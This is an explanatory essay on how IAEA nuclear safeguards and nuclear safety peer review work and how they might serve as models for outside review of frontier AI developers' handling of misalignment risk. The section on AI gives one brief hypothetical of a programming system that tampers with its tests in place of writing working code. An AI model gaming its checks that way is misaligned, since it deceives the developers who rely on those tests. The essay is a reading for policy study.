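# Nuclear safety peer review and nuclear safeguards as models for international assurance about AI safety

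## What is the difference between nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety review?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states do not use civil nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. In a nuclear safety review, experts from other countries or companies examine how well a reactor's operator, or the public body that regulates it, guards against accidents, and then give advice. Almost every state has accepted some form of safeguards, and a treaty requires most of them to do so, but an IAEA safety team comes only when a government asks for one.

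The difference has begun to matter outside the nuclear field, because people who want international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) often point to the IAEA. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) name OpenAI head Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among those who have proposed a similar agency for AI, and argue that the model would fail. They describe the IAEA as a promoter of nuclear energy and an inspector of nuclear material, but their argument does not address its safety reviews, which work on quite different principles.

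### The IAEA

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under its founding Statute, the agency is to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. The IAEA's *List of Member States* shows 180 members as of November 2024. All members meet in a General Conference. A 35-seat Board of Governors handles cases in which a state may have broken its safeguards agreement, and a permanent Secretariat employs the inspectors. The agency also publishes safety standards and organises the teams that compare a country's practice with them.

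### Safeguards, safety and security

Plutonium stored at a civil plant illustrates the difference between safety, security and safeguards. If a container leaks and contaminates the workers, safety has failed. If a thief steals some of the plutonium, security has failed. If the government that owns the store secretly moves some of it to a bomb workshop, it has defeated safeguards. A different party does the harm in each case, so a different party has to be watched or helped.

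A government's secret removal of nuclear material is called diversion. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion, for a state whose whole civil programme is under safeguards, as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find a weapon. It is enough that material has left its declared use without explanation. Inspectors also look for material and activities that the state never declared.

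The IAEA's separate glossary for safety and security defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation. Such harm can result from a badly trained crew or a worn valve, without anyone intending it.

Nuclear security is about criminal or other unauthorised acts, such as theft and sabotage. The state is responsible for protecting nuclear material from these acts, whereas safeguards are a check on the state itself. Security is harder to separate from safety, and according to the agency's glossary there is no exact distinction between them. Access controls and emergency plans serve both, and sabotage can cause the same release of radiation as a broken pump.

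### The treaties and the reviewing bodies

The legal foundation of most safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to *Treaties and Conventions* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, but have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

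The five weapon states have no such duty. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", under which it lists eligible facilities and the IAEA selects some of them for safeguards. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, and that 182 of these had comprehensive agreements, which cover a state's whole civil programme.

Reactor safety has its own treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). Governments adopted it in 1994, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read the report, send questions and discuss it at a meeting. The IAEA's overview, *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, describes the treaty as an "incentive" convention with a "non-coercive" review, meaning that it relies on shared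 interest and the opinion of peers rather than sanctions. The treaty had 98 parties in December 2025. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, notes that it has no verification provisions.

Apart from the convention, the IAEA sends expert teams to individual countries and plants. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security*, its safety and security department offers 19 such services, only at a member state's request, and the requesting party pays. Two matter most for a comparison with AI. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission examines how the staff of one nuclear plant run it. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines the national regulator and its rules, comparing them with the IAEA's safety standards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS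 review mission for first time* (2024).

Reactor operators have their own review bodies. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to promote what INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls "the highest levels of safety and reliability". Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, although several reactor startups are reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

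The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the worldwide counterpart. Operators founded it in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. WANO says it has more than 125 members, who run over 460 reactors. It is not a regulator and, according to the IAEA, has "no direct association with governments".

All of these safety reviews are peer reviews. The IAEA's safety and security glossary uses the term in its ordinary sense, an examination of competence "by others in the same occupation". In the nuclear industry, people who do the same work elsewhere examine an operator, a regulator or a national programme. They make recommendations but do not impose penalties.

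| | Safeguards | Safety peer review |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger** | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Accidents at nuclear plants |
| **The party under suspicion** | The state itself | None; reviewers presume that the host wants to avoid accidents |
| **The legal basis** | An agreement between the state and the IAEA, which the NPT makes compulsory for states without nuclear weapons | The CNS for national reports; an invitation for IAEA missions; membership for INPO and WANO |
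| **Who starts a visit** | The IAEA, under the terms of the agreement | The host government, for an IAEA mission; WANO aims to visit every member's station on a regular cycle |
| **What the visitors examine** | Nuclear material, the records that account for it, and facilities | Management, training, operation, maintenance and emergency plans at a plant; the rules and work of a regulator |
| **Who sees the result** | Governments, through the IAEA's annual safeguards report | The host and, after 90 days, the public, for an OSART mission, unless the host country objects; WANO keeps its findings confidential |
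| **What follows a bad result** | The Board of Governors can act against the state, and the case can go to the UN Security Council | Recommendations, and in an IAEA mission a follow-up visit |

Nuclear safety review, like safeguards, has a basis in law. The CNS is a legally binding treaty, and a party that fails to submit its report is in breach of it. But the other parties have no right to check the report on site, and no penalty to impose if they dislike what they read.

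Iran shows what the last row can mean for a state under safeguards. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in June, noted "with grave concern" that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. It attributed this partly to Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. Earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were by then back in effect, as the *U.S. Statement* (2025) had told the Board the previous November. So under safeguards, a refusal to cooperate is itself a finding that other governments can see and act on, whereas the IAEA makes no comparable finding about a government that never invites a safety mission.

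### Improving practice and giving assurance

A review can improve an organisation by showing its managers a weakness they had overlooked. It can also inform outsiders, and it provides assurance when it gives them justified confidence that a claim about the organisation is true. People who praise peer review do not always distinguish between these two functions. A single visit may serve both, but a plant can easily correct every fault its visitors found while its neighbours learn nothing about them.

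According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the purpose of nuclear safeguards is to verify that states are keeping their commitments. This is meant to assure the international community and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. The agency offers "credible assurances" rather than certainty. Safeguards inspections are not expected to make reactors run better.

The operators' associations are close to the opposite end. In its mission statement, WANO says it exists "purely to help its members" reach the highest levels of safety and reliability. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative defended the secrecy of its findings, saying that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" about a weak plant if nobody else will read what they write. He said the IAEA, by contrast, has to publicise what an OSART mission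 finds, but this overstates the agency's openness. According to the IAEA's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, the report at first goes only to the agency, the utility and the regulator, and the restriction lapses after 90 days unless the host country asks otherwise.

His main point is stronger. A plant manager who expects only advice has a reason to show the visitors what is going wrong, but has less reason to do so if a competitor or a hostile government will read the report. He suggested that WANO can tell the public what it does and how, which should give people some confidence that the industry polices itself. But a description of the procedure tells people living near a particular reactor very little about that reactor.

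According to the IAEA's overview of the CNS, the review serves both purposes, encouraging continued improvement and assuring the public that national arrangements meet international standards. Parties can also read one another's reports and "assure themselves" of this, according to the overview. The claim about improvement seems plausible, since a government has to examine its own arrangements to write about them. Whether the review provides assurance depends on the reader, because the main evidence is a report that the government wrote about itself. The report may reassure readers who already trust the government, but those who suspect it of hiding something can check it only against the answers to written questions and the discussion at the meeting, since there is no inspection.

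### The AI side of the comparison

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among the dangers that such models may pose is misalignment, the pursuit by an AI system of ends that its developer did not intend. A simple case would be a programming system that its developer trained to pass tests, and which learns to tamper with the tests instead of writing code that works. The developer does not want this to happen, any more than a utility wants a meltdown, and that is the first reason to look at nuclear safety as well as at safeguards when searching for a model. (AI companies also use the word "safeguards" for protections built into a model, such as a refusal to answer dangerous requests. That usage has nothing to do with the nuclear one.)

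Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. An outsider has two ways to check whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework.

One way to assess AI safety is to test the model. Evaluators give it tasks, such as breaking into a purpose-built computer network, and record what it does. The other way is to review the developer's safety management, meaning the people, rules, decisions and records by which it controls its risks. Reviewers might not use the model at all. They would ask who has the authority to halt a training run and whether that person has ever done so, and they would compare the developer's safety framework with the minutes of the meeting that approved the last release.

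Nuclear reviewers already make a similar distinction. The OSART brochure treats conservative design and sound construction as prerequisites for a safe plant, but adds that safety also depends on management, competent staff and adequate resources, which are what the team goes to see. The same distinction limits Afina and Lewis's objection that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. They point out that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software. This is a serious problem for inspecting AI the way inspectors account for plutonium, but much less of a problem for a review that consists of interviews, documents and watching people at work, because none of these depends on a physical trace.

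Such a review has its own weaknesses. A well-run developer could still produce a misaligned model, just as a well-run plant can have a defective part. Records and interviews are also easier to fake than the isotopes in a dust sample. This is a serious problem when reviewers come because they distrust the host, though it hardly matters when the host wants to learn from the review.

Frontier AI developers compete with one another, and some work in countries whose governments are also rivals. Suppose two such developers agreed to let outside experts review how each manages the risk of misalignment, without inspecting the models. Could the arrangement follow the pattern of nuclear peer review? Would it give either developer good reason to believe the other was being careful, or would it only help each improve its own work?

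## How do safeguards let distrustful states check one another?

A government that suspects its neighbour of working on a bomb usually has no right to send its own inspectors. Under the NPT, both governments instead open their civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, and each relies on what the agency concludes about the other. As in a financial audit, each state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the records against the material.

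Most of the rules come from a 1972 IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153. States without nuclear weapons sign agreements with the agency based on this template.

### A safeguards agreement, step by step

The state first accepts safeguards on its whole civil programme, so it cannot choose which plants to open. It may still withdraw material for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel, after informing the agency.

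The state then declares to the agency all the material under safeguards, in a list due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each facility, including the layout and how material moves through it. The agency uses the design information to define "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where staff can measure all the material that enters and leaves. Inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches the design the state submitted.

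From then on the state keeps accounts for every area and reports changes in the stock each month. From time to time the plant's staff also measure everything that is physically there, and the state compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted any, because no scale or chemical analysis is exact and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

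The agency's inspectors then check the state's figures. They compare the state's reports with the plant's records and make independent measurements. They watch the staff take samples and obtain duplicates for themselves, and they check that the instruments are properly calibrated. Where the state has agreed, they also install cameras and put seals on containers so that they can tell if anyone opens one between visits.

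The IAEA template also limits what inspectors may do. On routine visits they may only read the accounting records and go to agreed "strategic points". The state can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany those it accepts. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other places, but they may make some visits unannounced. If inspectors need to go elsewhere, the agency can seek a "special inspection", which requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the Board of Governors can call on it to give access.

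The agency must also protect industrial secrets, and a state can ask inspectors to study its most sensitive drawings on its own premises. A rival government therefore learns what the agency concluded without seeing how the plant works, which makes it easier for states to let inspectors in.

At the end of each accounting period, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. It also draws a yearly conclusion about the state as a whole. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before. They worked at over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days each, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states.

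### How much material, and how soon

The formal objective of safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The template gives no number for either phrase, but the agency has since set numbers for both.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the values from the agency's glossary. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from less than 1% in natural uranium to 20% or more in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg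 of uranium-235. These values allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that can explode.

The agency should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the time the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a passage of the glossary that pessimistically assumes the state already has every secret workshop it needs, has practised on dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, so that only the conversion of the material remains.

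The agency usually aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. It may accept longer times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

### Why accounting is not enough

Consider a large reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Suppose that it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and that the measurements behind its yearly balance have an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1% of that amount:

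0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg, or 10 significant quantities

If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no diversion would still appear to have lost or gained more than 80 kg in about one year in three, so inspectors cannot treat every such discrepancy as a diversion. If they accept one false alarm in every 20 years without diversion, they should raise the alarm only when at least 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations) is unaccounted for. The chance of detecting a real diversion is then as follows.

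| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

If a state took enough nuclear material for one bomb, it would barely change the odds of its accounts showing anything unusual. Even if it took enough for ten, there would still be about a three in four chance that the accounts would show nothing unusual. The accounts are also balanced yearly, which is far too late to meet a goal of detecting the loss within a month.

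A monthly balance would help if the state took the plutonium all at once. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so the uncertainty falls to under 7 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of about 22 kg. But a full count may mean stopping the plant and emptying its tanks and pipes, which no operator wants to do every month. A patient state could also take a little at a time. If a badly calibrated instrument causes the 1% error, the error runs in the same direction every month and still adds up to 80 kg over a year.

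For this reason the IAEA template adds containment and surveillance to the accounts as "important complementary measures". These let inspectors look for the removal itself as well as for a gap in the figures. Whoever steals the plutonium has to carry or pump it out of a heavily shielded building with few exits. Inspectors who have checked the building against its drawings know where those exits are and can watch them. An IAEA paper for its General Conference lists the means as seals, cameras, people, and monitors for movement, radiation and power. A radiation monitor at a door might detect one kilogram of plutonium that would never show in the yearly balance.

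Cameras can fail, and a seal shows only that nobody has opened the container since an inspector closed it. When these methods fall short, inspectors have to go back to measuring the material, so measurement and monitoring compensate for each other's failures.

Inspectors also spend a lot of time at such a plant. The template caps routine inspection at 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's yearly plutonium throughput in kilograms. For 8,000 kg, the cap is about 2,680 person-days of up to eight hours each, enough to keep two inspectors in the plant around the clock all year. The cap for a reactor is 50 person-days. Inspectors who are always there can watch a transfer as it happens. Nobody can give a single reliable figure for the combined chance of detection, but a thief would have to falsify the accounts and defeat the cameras and seals without the inspectors noticing.

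### Material that a state never declared

Auditing the nuclear material a state declares does not detect what it hides. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, and inspectors visited its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

According to its own account of how it strengthened safeguards, the IAEA learned from this period, which also included a dispute with North Korea, that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. The agency could do some of this under existing agreements. For the rest it needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for an Additional Protocol, which a state may sign in addition to its existing agreement.

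A state with an Additional Protocol also declares activities that may involve no accountable material, such as uranium mining, some research and the manufacture of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since microscopic particles can reveal whether somebody has enriched uranium nearby. But the NPT does not oblige any state to sign the protocol.

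The agency's conclusion about a state depends on how much it has been able to see. For a state without the protocol, it normally concludes only that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the protocol is in force and no questions remain open, it may conclude that all the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

The IAEA's conclusion about the five recognised weapon states is much narrower. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's finding that material in "selected facilities" had remained in peaceful activities or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. The United States and China can therefore learn very little about each other's nuclear work from the IAEA. Safeguards were never meant to give rivals the same strong assurance about weapon states that they give about states that have renounced nuclear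 weapons.

### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors find a problem they cannot resolve, the director general reports it to the Board. Under the template, the Board can act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to show that a diversion took place. Before acting, the Board must weigh how much assurance the agency has and give the state every reasonable chance to provide more.

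The IAEA's Board can then report the state to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild, mainly the loss of technical help and membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. It did so after the Board reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council first told Iran to halt certain nuclear work, then passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran carried on.

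### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA signed a deal in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended it in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

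The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, gives precise estimates for the period before the agency lost access. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material, which would need little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

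The agency said it could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Iran had let inspectors into only one site, the Bushehr power station, whose fuel is of little interest to a bomb-maker. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

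In November 2026 the agency was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By then inspectors had gone 17 months without seeing material that they aim to check monthly. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), in its Persian text of Grossi's report, stressed instead that the agency's inability to verify the material did not prove a diversion. Both are fair readings of the agency's position, since it cannot rule out a diversion but has not accused Iran of moving the uranium to a weapons programme.

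Iran had a security reason for refusing, though it may have had other motives too. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran said that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also worried about leaks, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. The template's secrecy rules are meant to protect a state's industry, and they are much less reassuring to a government that expects its enemies to use an inspector's findings to choose targets.

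### What the method depends on

Safeguards work as well as they do partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and a bomb needs kilograms of them. The agency can therefore say how much material would matter and how far its measurements fall short of detecting that amount. Proposals to apply the method to AI have to count something else, such as advanced computer chips.

Inspectors must also verify a state's figures independently, by taking their own samples and checking their own seals. Until they do, the state's accounts deserve no more trust than the state itself. This verification depends on access. In Iran, 17 months of satellite pictures and letters could not replace a visit to the tunnels.

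The state also agreed beforehand what would count as a breach, so the agency does not have to prove what an Iranian official intended or persuade other governments that missing uranium is a problem. An agreed rule still does not end every argument. When the Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran, Russia and China declared that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association.

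The system is weakest at the last requirement, which is that somebody acts on the finding. The September resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, but Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Security Council action. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* judged concrete action unlikely. The same procedure led to sanctions in 2006. The agency can tell governments that it can no longer track the uranium, but it cannot make them agree on a response.

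## Why did states make safeguards binding but leave reactor safety to each country?

Most governments accepted binding safeguards because they feared that a neighbour might secretly build a bomb, and opening their own civil plants to inspectors gave them assurance about everyone else's in return. Binding rules on reactor safety were a worse deal for the countries with the most reactors, which would have had to pay for most of the improvements. Several of those countries resisted such rules when governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) in the early 1990s, and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

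Lawyers and officials have given a range of other reasons. Washington, in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), collected most of them, drawing heavily on the lawyer Paul Szasz, whose book on the agency's law the IAEA published in 1970:

- Governments saw diversion as a matter of national security and accidents as a domestic concern.
- Safeguards rest on the NPT, and safety controls had no equivalent treaty.
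- The IAEA feared that people would blame it for an accident at a plant where it had enforced safety measures.
- Reactors differ too much in design for one set of rules.
- Safety is expensive, and countries differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of electricity.
- Governments did not want outsiders to interfere with their sovereign right to regulate their own plants.

All of these explanations are partly true, but a reason that applies equally to safeguards and safety cannot explain why states treated them differently. Sovereignty is the obvious example, since safeguards inspectors intrude on it too.

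### The plans of 1946 and the IAEA Statute

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share atomic knowledge, but only once acceptable and reciprocal safeguards were in place. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), this was the first public proposal for safeguards. Other countries wanted the knowledge, so from the beginning they had a reason to accept the inspections that came with it.

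The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a US government working paper of 1946, proposed that an international authority own and manage all "dangerous atomic activities", leaving only harmless work to countries and companies. Later that year Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, turned this into a formal proposal for an authority that would control every phase of the development and use of atomic energy. A body that owned the plants would have had to prevent both accidents and thefts, so the plan did not need separate systems for safeguards and safety.

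The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan and proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, which the United States rejected. Governments did not try again until Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, and by then nobody was proposing international ownership of the whole industry.

The IAEA's Statute, which governments approved in 1956, still treated safeguards and safety in almost the same way. The agency could apply both safeguards and safety standards to projects that it helped with materials, equipment or information, and to other activities if the states concerned asked. Under Article XII, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the same inspectors would check that a state had kept its promise not to use the agency's help for military purposes and that it had taken the required health and safety measures. If it had failed to do either,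 the Board of Governors would tell it to fix the problem.

The Statute also required the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States" in all its activities. In 1957, then, neither the law nor the principle of sovereignty favoured safeguards over safety.

### The safety inspections that never took place

The IAEA's Board approved rules for safety inspections on 31 March 1960, ten months before it approved the first safeguards system, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). A 1960 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* argued that countries should work out safety regulations together because nuclear specialists were scarce and expensive and every country had to solve much the same problems.

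*The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (IAEA, 1960) set out the safety rules for states that wanted the agency's help with a project, such as a research reactor. The state described the project and proposed the safety standards it would follow. The agency decided whether these were good enough and could insist on changes. The two sides then signed an agreement. Each year the state had to report any radiation doses above the limit and any radioactive waste it had disposed of. It also had to notify the agency of a major incident within 48 hours of detecting it.

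The IAEA could inspect a project up to twice a year if it involved more than a set amount of radioactive material or radiation. It could also carry out extra inspections after a major incident or on its Board's orders. An IAEA paper on inspectors, prepared for the agency's 1960 General Conference, mentions these "special inspections" alongside those planned for safeguards.

The agency's safety rules, like its early safeguards, applied only to projects that it assisted, unless a state volunteered others. This left a large gap, because a country that built a reactor by itself, or bought one directly from another country, did not have to accept either.

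Even within these limits, the agency hardly used its powers. According to Washington, the agency signed a few agreements that allowed inspections but never carried out a safety inspection uninvited. In April 1976 the IAEA reissued the rules as *The Agency's Safety Standards and Measures*, which used the term "safety missions" instead of inspections. These missions normally required an invitation. The agency could in theory start one itself, but by the 1990s it had never done so.

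Fear of blame may explain some of this restraint. Szasz found that in its early years the agency worried about moral, if not legal, liability for an accident. The 1960 rules dealt with legal liability by making the state responsible for safety measures and stating that the agency had "no liability whatsoever", but they could not protect the agency's reputation if a reactor it had just inspected had an accident. Safeguards carry a similar risk, however, and the agency accepted it. When Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA was badly embarrassed, and governments responded by giving its inspectors more to do. Fear of blame might therefore account for the new agency's caution in the 1960s, but it cannot explain why safety inspections stayed voluntary for decades.

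Szasz also observed that the agency's projects mostly involved small reactors, and that over the years the Board and the staff came to think a government's own interest in running them safely was "a sufficient surety". A meltdown harms a government's own people first and destroys an expensive power station. But a government diverts plutonium because it expects to gain, so its own interests can't be treated as a guarantee against diversion. Unlike the fear of blame, this reason applies to safety but not to safeguards.

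### How safeguards became compulsory

At first, safeguards were hardly stronger than the safety rules. The NPT strengthened them, and governments pushed for it because nuclear weapons were spreading. France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments expected others to follow. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to look for common ground on nuclear arms control. The existing safeguards covered individual plants and supplies of fuel, which was clearly too little to stop a determined country from building a bomb. Latin American states agreed on a regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1967, and the NPT followed in 1968, about ten years after Ireland first proposed such a treaty.

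The two superpowers wanted the NPT, and its heaviest duties fell on countries without nuclear weapons. In return, those countries received promises of disarmament talks and access to peaceful nuclear technology, along with assurance that their neighbours were not building nuclear weapons.

In 1960 safeguards had no general treaty behind them, and governments wrote one when they wanted it. The lack of a safety treaty therefore explains very little unless we also know why governments did not want one.

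In the 1960s, states probably left reactor safety to each country because they did not think other countries' accidents affected them. In 1957, the year the IAEA opened, a reactor had caught fire at Windscale in England and a tank of nuclear waste had exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which kept the explosion secret. But according to Szasz, few accidents before Three Mile Island in 1979 had significant effects across borders. The IAEA concentrated on giving safety advice, and in 1974 it began a programme that produced five voluntary codes of practice, covering government organisation, the choice of sites, design, operation and quality assurance.

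### What Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 tested this explanation. The plant was about 250 miles from the nearest international border, yet its radioactive material spread far into Europe. If governments had left safety to each country only because they thought accidents would not affect other countries, they should have wanted binding controls afterward.

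States did agree on some binding law quickly. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's General Conference approved two conventions. One requires a state to notify other countries of an accident that could send radiation across their borders. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help in an emergency. Within hours, 51 countries signed. The agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, but Washington notes that governments were not then ready to make them binding.

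Both conventions apply once an accident has happened. A government can keep its promise to warn its neighbours without rebuilding its reactors or admitting foreign inspectors. Chernobyl had convinced governments that accidents were an international problem, but the first obligations they accepted required little change from them.

Governments also became more willing to invite reviewers after Chernobyl. The IAEA had started its OSART missions to nuclear plants in 1982, after Three Mile Island, and carried out 13 between 1983 and 1986. After Chernobyl it did at least one a month. The Soviet Union, which had been reluctant to cooperate, invited the agency's director general to Chernobyl and chose to explain the accident at the IAEA. This fits a pattern Fischer noticed over the agency's first 40 years, in which governments with advanced nuclear industries limited its role except when things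 went badly.

Governments welcomed some peer reviews, but many were reluctant when the agency proposed in the 1980s to expand them, including reviews of national regulators.

### The bargain behind the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Government experts negotiated the CNS between 1992 and 1994. Countries with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted compulsory safety controls run by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programmes, along with regulators and nuclear engineers, preferred a treaty based on incentives. They argued that a state's "enlightened self-interest" in safety would be stronger than any outside control. Szasz had found the same idea in the IAEA's handling of small research reactors, but this argument applied it to every nuclear power station in the world.

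After Chernobyl, it was harder to believe that self-interest would lead every country to keep its reactors safe. A government can know that a reactor is dangerous and still run it to avoid blackouts. As Washington points out, the Soviet Union had built a type of reactor that Western regulators would never have licensed, because it cared more about solving its energy problems than about the chance of an accident. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its former republics also had to choose between energy and safety. Armenia had closed its Soviet-designed plant at Medzamor in 1989, after an earthquake killed at least 25,000 people, but later restarted it because the country was so short of energy.

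The negotiators faced this problem when they discussed unsafe plants. Under the CNS, a state that cannot make a plant safe enough must shut it down "as soon as practically possible". The wording is soft because some states said they could not afford to close any reactors without compensation.

The negotiators also disagreed about money for technical help. China and most developing countries thought the treaty should include help for countries that needed to improve their plants, but the main Western countries did not want an obligation to provide it. They also worried that a state could then get help with nuclear safety without making binding promises against proliferation, which would weaken one of the inducements to join the NPT. The final text includes technical cooperation in the treaty's objectives but creates no separate duty to provide it.

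The treaty that came out of these talks made it a legal duty for each party to have a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. But no party has to adopt the IAEA's technical standards. A party that does not use them should explain to the others how its own rules protect people at least as well. Writing for Greenpeace, Carroll (1997) pointed out in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* that such a treaty can work only as far as the parties share an interest in improving safety.

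### The attempts after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and had reported the year before that it was meeting its obligations. After the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, and the agency put forward similar ideas. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

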